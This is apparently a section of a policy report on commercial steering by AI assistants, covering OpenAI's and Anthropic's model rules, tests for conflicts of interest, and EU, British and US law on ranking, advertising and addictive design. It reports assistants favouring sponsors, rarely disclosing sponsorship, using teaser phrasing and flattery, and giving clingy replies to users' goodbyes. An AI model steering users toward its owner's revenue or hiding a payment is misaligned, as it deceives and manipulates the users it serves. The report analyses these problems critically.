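Anthropic and OpenAI both subsidize their free plans. ChatGPT shows ads, but they cover only a small part of what its free users cost. Anthropic says it invests in smaller models to keep its free plan good, and that it may offer cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. Ji and colleagues find that when computing gets cheaper, a company may show fewer ads to some users and still earn more from advertising overall, because better service makes the remaining ads more valuable. Cheaper computing therefore makes an ad-free plan easier to afford but doesn't necessarily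 give a company more reason to offer one.

Both companies' positions seemed unchanged in October 2026, when OpenAI was still extending its advertising and Anthropic's post was still online. Anthropic has not ruled out changing its position, promising only to be "transparent about our reasons" if it does.

### Rules written for the model

Both companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI used its document, the Model Spec, to tell its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. That September it added a section to the Model Spec called "No other objectives", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Describing the section in March 2026, OpenAI said it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages (its own hidden instructions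 to the model) to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions line by line. He found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and reported no change in the "red-line principles", which include the promise about system messages.

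These commitments are useful because they cover self-preferencing and engagement as well as ads. But the word "non-beneficial" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company decides which extra minutes benefit the user, and it could set a target for daily users without violating the wording.

The promise about system messages applies to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not require them to. The document also ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Objectivity is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. A travel site that tells a GPT model to favour three airlines may therefore be using the model as OpenAI intended, provided it follows OpenAI's other rules.

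Because a developer's instruction outranks a user's, the travellers' requests that worked so well in the replication of the flight experiments might fail with a newer model that applied this hierarchy more strictly. The model might go on favouring the sponsor unless a rule about honesty or harm stopped it. OpenAI gives developers so much freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. This reasoning holds for restrictions people notice, but most people don't notice a sponsor's influence.

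Models also break the rules. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that OpenAI itself says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, partly because training can accidentally teach the opposite of what a rule requires. The teasers of March 2026 may be an example. "No other objectives" had been in the Model Spec for six months when users complained about the teasers. The rule didn't prevent them, but it gave critics a standard to hold the company to. On March 16, the day the teasers disappeared from the website, OpenAI's release notes announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing". The notes call it an update to the model, while the outside tests pointed to the system prompt, and it could have involved both.

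OpenAI also says the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product. Features such as notifications and the advertising system affect users even when the model follows every rule.

Anthropic's constitution, which guides how the company trains Claude, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a caring friend is, and should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for their customers but may not turn it against those customers.

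It isn't clear which approach works better against steering. A specific rule is easier to test, but good judgment might cover cases no rule mentions. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was released before that version of the constitution, did well in the payday-loan test but rarely disclosed the sponsorship in the flight experiments.

### Letting users choose

Users could also choose who ranks their feed, or get a neutral comparison and a reason for each recommendation. If they could replace the platform's ranking with another company's, the platform would lose much of its power to steer them. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used on X shows that an outsider can rerank a feed without the platform's help, at least on a computer. But a company that supplies the new ranking would also have to earn money, and might end up with the same motives.

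The larger problem is that few people change their settings. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes when they had to turn on a setting to do so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. A rule that makes a neutral ranking available in a menu will therefore achieve far less than one that makes it the default.

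Negative feedback from a few users can improve recommendations for everyone else. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what others would dislike, users rated posts as more worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Some people abuse feedback controls, for example by reporting opponents' posts, so platforms have to limit how much any one person's clicks count.

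Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence on whether explanations affect retention, though retention and engagement rose on one platform when it told users that someone they knew had clicked on an item. That explanation may have been true, but it also advertised the item. In a chatbot, the model that makes the recommendation also writes the reasons for it, and the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment gave plenty of reasons for choosing sponsored books. Reasons are more useful when users can check them, for instance when the assistant lists the options it rejected, with prices. Assistants could do this by default for purchases, so that users wouldn't have to know to ask for it.

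### Testing for a conflict of interest before release

A company could also test each new version for steering before release. OpenAI has published a set of tests based on the Model Spec, and the later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s on them.

An overall score is little use for detecting steering, because the tests try to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with few examples. If 5 of 500 tests concerned commercial influence, a model could fail all 5 and lose only one percentage point.

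A simple test could show whether a conflict of interest affects an assistant's recommendations. The tester asks the assistant to choose between two similar hotels, giving it everything else it would receive in real use. The tester repeats the question many times with hotel A paying the assistant's owner, then many times with hotel B paying. If the assistant recommends A in 58% of answers when A pays and 46% when B pays, changing who pays has shifted how often it recommends A by 12 percentage points. The tester doesn't need to judge which hotel is better. The same method can detect self-preferencing if the tester swaps which product is labeled as the owner's, though the assistant may recognize a famous product anyway.

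Swapping payments would miss the drift toward commercial subjects, because no individual advertiser gains from it. The company could detect the drift by asking each version the same questions about sleep, tiredness and similar problems, and tracking how often the answers mention something to buy. An increase might have an innocent explanation, such as a better search tool. The company would also have to be willing to delay a release that users like, which OpenAI did not do with the GPT-4o update.

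### Can any ranking be neutral?

All these proposals face the objection that neutrality is impossible. When Google's critics called for "search neutrality", the law professor James Grimmelmann replied in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010). He examined eight proposed principles and found none of them workable as a general rule. A search engine can't treat all websites equally, because its purpose is to rank some above others. It also can't be objective in any simple way, because relevance depends on what the person searching wants. Whenever an engine changes its ranking, some sites lose visitors and can call the change biased.

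Even chronological order favours people who post often. The argument applies at least as strongly to assistants. An assistant that names a single hotel has to decide how much price matters compared with location, and there is no neutral formula for weighing the two.

The objection does not apply to a narrower standard, under which the owner's gain must not change the result. This standard turns the definition of steering into a rule. An assistant may prefer quiet hotels, famous brands or long reviews if it would do so even when the owner earned nothing from those preferences. It may recommend the owner's map service if it would also recommend that service under a stranger's ownership. Qiu and Mei list three practical requirements for commercial influence that people could trust. Users or auditors must be able to find out that somebody intervened, estimate what the answer would have been otherwise,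 and discount or reverse the effect. The narrower standard depends on the second requirement.

The standard works well for a commission, which a tester can switch on and off, but less well for engagement, because the company gains from return visits whether people come back out of habit or because the service is good. A ranking tuned for return visits might be much the same as one designed only to benefit users. To show which goal it was following, the company would need an independent measure of what users value, such as surveys.

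The standard also permits a good deal of harm. An assistant that ignores every new company can meet it, and so can a feed full of quarrels that earn the owner nothing. The standard fits systems whose owners present them as advisers, but it would be odd to apply it to an airline's own chatbot, which everybody expects to sell that airline's tickets.

In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann later defended roughly this kind of duty. He treated a search engine as an adviser whose owner owes users an honest judgment of what is relevant to them. The causal standard is stricter than honesty. The company that chose version B for its revenue may sincerely believe that people with poor sleep should hear more about mattresses, and its staff may never have told the model about advertisers, but the model's advice has still changed because of what the company earns.

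## Legal duties on ranking, advertising and self-preferencing

OpenAI relaxed its own early limits on ads, but a company can't relax its legal duties. No law in the European Union, Britain or the United States bans steering as such, but a company can break competition rules by favouring its own services, or consumer law by hiding a payment. Legislators wrote most of these rules before AI assistants were common, so a company's duties often depend on whether its chatbot counts as a search engine, a platform or neither.

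### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in the category before.

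The new duties begin in January 2027. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them (Burges Salmon, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, 2026).

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to minors, mental well-being, media pluralism and consumer protection, and OpenAI must consider how its algorithms and its system for choosing ads contribute to them. The Act doesn't name commercial steering, but an assistant that sent millions of Europeans to worse products would plausibly harm consumer protection. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should also cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers.

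Article 37 requires OpenAI to pay an independent firm for a yearly audit. The first platforms to come under the Act published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On a similar schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would be published in the spring of 2028. The auditor checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act, so it would have a reason to look for steering only if it considered steering one of the risks OpenAI should have assessed.

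Article 39 requires a public, searchable database of ads. Each entry must show the ad, the advertiser, who paid for it, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people saw it, and must stay online for a year after the ad last appears. With those dates, researchers comparing ChatGPT's recommendations before and after a brand starts advertising would no longer have to guess when it started.

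Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can request data that is already publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, is using the route for vetted researchers to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could cover ChatGPT's logs and search results, although OpenAI could object that they contain trade secrets. The process may also be slow. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them.

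### Duties that cover only platforms

The Digital Services Act distinguishes search engines from online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public, as Reddit does. Some of the Act's most relevant articles apply only to platforms.

| Duty | Article | Online platforms | Search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulative interface design | 25 | Yes | No |
| Label each ad and explain its targeting | 26 | Yes | No |
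| Explain how recommendations work | 27 | Yes | No |
| Protect minors, with no ads based on profiling them | 28 | Yes | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 34–35 | Very large only | Very large only |
| Independent audit | 37 | Very large only | Very large only |
| Offer recommendations without profiling | 38 | Very large only | Very large only |
| Public ad database | 39 | Very large only | Very large only |
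| Data access for researchers | 40 | Very large only | Very large only |

PPC Land lists Articles 26 and 28 among the rules that apply to ChatGPT on designation. That seems to be a mistake, unless part of ChatGPT also qualifies as a platform, as its public gallery of custom chatbots conceivably might.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for the deceptive design of its paid blue checkmarks, its faulty ad database and its obstruction of researchers. The Commission could fine OpenAI for a similarly faulty ad database or for obstructing researchers, but it would have to find another legal basis to fine it for a comparable deceptive design.

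Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, but the Act defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". Taken literally, that definition means a search engine can't have a recommender system. Legislators evidently meant to include search engines, since both the article and the European Parliament's summary of the law name them. For ChatGPT, the duty might mean offering a search that ignores the user's stored memories and past chats.

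### Chat without search

It is unsettled whether the designation covers answers ChatGPT writes without searching the web. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users "including by searching the web", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* (2026). The 159.1 million users are those of the search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that they are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. They add that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging.

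Article 34 arguably covers ordinary chat too, because it applies to risks from a service "and its related systems", and the same model writes answers with and without a search. If regulators disagree, the Act would protect a user who asks ChatGPT for a good mattress when it searches for the answer, but might not when it answers without searching. Any preference for certain brands that the model learned in training would then be hardest to examine in answers written without a search, where it matters most.

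### The Google Shopping judgment

European law on self-preferencing developed largely through cases against Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for showing its own price-comparison results in a prominent box while its algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down the page. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the fine on September 10, 2024.

The court relied on the circumstances of the case, in which Google applied its demotion algorithms to rivals but not to itself, users mostly clicked on the first few results, and the rivals depended on traffic from Google that they couldn't effectively replace. It did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products. The court also rejected Google's argument that the Commission should have met the stricter test that applies when a company refuses to share something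 indispensable, because Google had already let its rivals into the results and then treated them worse.

Google also argued that the Commission should have compared the market with how it would have looked without the abuse. The court agreed that the Commission must show the conduct caused the harm, but held that such a comparison is only one way to do so. A regulator can therefore win a case without the kind of comparison that researchers need to measure steering.

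The judgment came almost fourteen years after the investigation opened. That delay is one reason the EU wrote a rule that applies in advance.

### Article 6(5) and the fine of 2026

Article 6(5) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) forbids a "gatekeeper", a very large company designated by the European Commission, from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in Google Search and another €430 million over its app store, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

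The decision itself, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026) describes the three-part test that the Commission applied, which is easiest to follow with hotels:

- Google must offer a service distinct from search. Its hotel box lets users filter by date and compare prices, so it does more than find web pages.
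- Other companies must offer something similar that also appears in the results, as hotel-booking sites do.
- Google must treat its own service better. Its box had an interactive map, photos and prices, and no rival could display an equivalent.

A service can also be distinct because of where its information comes from. Google's sports panel relied mostly on licensed data, so the Commission concluded that the panel wasn't a result of searching the web. The Commission also rejected the idea that rivals could gain equal prominence by supplying data to Google's box, since this would make them suppliers to a service they compete with.

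Unlike in the Shopping case, the Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had suffered harm, but the investigation still took 28 months. The fine was about 0.13% of the €357 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2025. Further penalties are a more serious threat. If Google fails to comply, the Commission can take another decision and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €49 million, for each day. At the maximum rate, these penalties would exceed the original fine in ten days.

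Google changed its European search results on September 8. The new layout puts one specialized search engine at the top, followed by two more with fewer details and then a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google described this as the biggest drop in quality in its search engine's history. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind that claim comes from Google.

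### Do the EU's rules reach AI answers?

The July decision leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and the Commission said it would continue to discuss these proposals.

The Digital Markets Act defines ranking broadly enough to cover an AI answer. The definition applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented", so Google couldn't avoid the ban on self-preferencing by recommending one hotel instead of listing ten. It is harder to establish whether Google has favoured a service distinct from its search engine. If AI Overviews cited YouTube more than equally relevant videos elsewhere, the ban would probably apply, because the Commission has designated YouTube separately from Google Search. It is less clear whether the ban covers AI Mode's links to pages of Google results, since those pages belong to the same search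 engine.

The Commission could also treat the AI answer as a distinct service and object to its placement above the links. PPC Land notes that the reasoning about licensed sports data could apply to other features built mainly on licensed content. But it also mentions that a Frankfurt court considering AI Overviews took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product.

Article 6(5) doesn't bind OpenAI because OpenAI is not a gatekeeper. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's new status as a search engine makes designating OpenAI as a gatekeeper less far-fetched. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, its service has had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. ChatGPT's search passed that number only in 2025, so the Commission would have to show through a market investigation that OpenAI is a gatekeeper.

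Other European cases concern Google's power over what AI systems can read and cite. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode harms competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July 2026, it specified how Google must share search data with competitors, including chatbots that search the web (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 2026). Google has appealed that order (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

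### Britain's fair-ranking rule

The British rule for Google explicitly covers AI answers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed it in June 2026, and Google has until December 17 to comply. It applies to unpaid results in ordinary search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google may not take into account whether a publisher:

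- advertises on Google,
- has any other commercial arrangement with Google,
- has kept its content out of Google's AI, or
- has exercised its legal rights against Google.

A "publisher" is anyone who puts content on the web, so the rule protects hotels as well as newspapers. It comes close to a ban on steering, because it keeps Google's commercial interest out of the ranking while letting Google decide what makes a page relevant. It would also forbid Google to penalize sites for opting out of Gemini. Such a penalty is one possible reason these sites appear less often in AI Overviews.

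Google must also apply "the same, objective criteria" to its own products and to equivalent ones. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted a definition of "objective" that outsiders could verify, but the CMA considered the ordinary meaning clear enough. The requirement leaves some room for favouritism. For example, if Google rewarded videos that start quickly inside its own results page, YouTube might benefit most even though the same criterion applied to all videos.

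Google warned that the rule could discourage it from launching new features in Britain. In response, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) exempts new features for up to six months while Google finds out how useful they are. The exemption covers only how Google treats its own products compared with others', so Google can't use a trial period to reward advertisers.

The rule does not cover paid results. The CMA's 2025 designation of Google's search business does not cover the separate Gemini app or ChatGPT.

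### Payment that users can't see

Consumer law applies to companies of any size. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Since 2022, point 11a of the list has prohibited showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking.

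According to the 2019 directive that added this point, the payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale. In the example of the two hotels, if hotel B agreed to pay a commission of 12 instead of 2 in return for a higher ranking, the assistant's owner would have to disclose that. A general listing fee that every hotel pays doesn't count as payment for a higher ranking.

The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents it, so a recommendation in a chatbot's prose could count as ranking. But point 11a applies only when a consumer makes an "online search query", and a court would still have to decide whether that covers someone who tells a chatbot they are tired and is recommended vitamins. Point 11a doesn't cover self-preferencing, because nobody pays the owner for the better place. It probably doesn't cover software that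 comes to favour profitable hotels without any agreement with them, either. The directive's general ban on misleading omissions could still apply to these cases, but a regulator would have to show that the missing information was likely to change consumers' decisions.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission accused LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, of presenting its rankings as objective while selling places to the highest bidder. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. A booking site whose assistant presented a sponsored flight as its honest advice could face a similar accusation.

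Section 5 also gives some legal force to voluntary promises. If OpenAI's promise of answer independence were false, the FTC could treat it as deceptive without an AI-specific law. However, the FTC would need evidence, and it generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

Both laws mainly require disclosure. A company that clearly labels a sponsored recommendation has usually met its duty, even if most people still follow the recommendation, as they did in the book experiment. Neither law requires the company to say what it would have recommended without the payment.

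### Products that are hard to leave

The EU is using the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk to act against addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the harm from features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalized feed. On July 10 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram. None of these findings is final, and the companies can reply to them.

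The ban on manipulative design covers only platforms, but the duty to reduce risks to mental well-being also covers very large search engines. From January, the Commission could therefore ask OpenAI how it has assessed flattery, teasers or emotional attachment, at least to the extent that ordinary chat falls under the designation. A case could take a while, as the shopping platform Temu received its first fine two years after its designation.

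American plaintiffs have gone to court over the same features. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms for children. The companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles case focused on the apps' design rather than users' posts, because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for those posts. A chatbot's owner may find that protection harder to claim, since its own model writes the messages.

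New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to tell users that they are talking to software. California's law also requires companies to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but legislators removed that restriction. Neither law specifically prohibits the clingy replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

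The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalization, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. The Digital Services Act took a little over three years from proposal to full application. At that pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would apply in early 2030.

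The American proposal that deals most directly with advertising in assistants is narrower. Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors but not to adults. For ChatGPT, the bill would mainly turn OpenAI's existing promise to keep ads away from minors into a legal duty. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, Markey will have to introduce it again.

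### The case for and against new rules

The best argument for new rules is that the existing ones depend on a product's legal category. For example, an assistant might give more links to newspapers that have sold its developer a licence. From December 17, Google is banned from doing this in AI Mode in Britain. The same rule doesn't stop Google from doing it in the Gemini app, or OpenAI from doing it in ChatGPT, although readers would be equally unaware of it. Advertising labels can't close this gap, because nobody has paid for an advertisement.

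New rules may also help honest companies, because the kind of commitment that Hagiu and Jullien recommend is more believable when it is backed by a legal duty and outside inspection than when a company announces it in a blog post.

Compliance has real costs, though most of the evidence for them comes from the companies that would pay them. Google (2025) told the Commission that thousands of its employees had worked on complying with the Digital Markets Act, and that it still didn't know what the Commission would accept. The rules can also hurt people they were not aimed at. Google's vice-president Nick Fox says the new European results favour "online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses", and a hotel could plausibly lose direct bookings when a comparison site appears at the top of the page. Associations of European railways, airlines and hotels supported the July decision, but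 CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) describes the practical details of compliance as unresolved.

A rule can also prevent a product's design from changing. Lawmakers accepted that the Digital Markets Act might make services somewhat worse for users in the short run, in exchange for more competition later. Franck and Hartl (2025) argue in *Coping with Undesirable Effects of DMA Implementation* that the Act's rigidity can cause more serious side effects. The Commission doesn't have to analyse effects, so it can order a change without first showing that users will benefit. The problem may be worse for assistants. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that OpenAI will have to assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, even though its models and features change constantly and there is little guidance on how to do the assessments.

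The First Amendment is a further obstacle to American rules on ranking. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York held that the amendment protected a search engine's choice of which political content to show. Courts are more willing to accept a duty to disclose payment than a duty to rank in a certain way.

These objections apply most strongly to rules about what a page or an answer must look like. The European decision concerns the prominence of Google's boxes, so Google can comply by removing useful features. The British rule concerns the reasons for a ranking, so Google can keep any layout as long as money and ownership don't decide what appears in it. Extending the British approach to large assistants would restrict their design less, but it would be harder to enforce. A regulator can see that a price is missing from a screen, but it would need OpenAI's internal records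 to find out why an answer favoured a brand.
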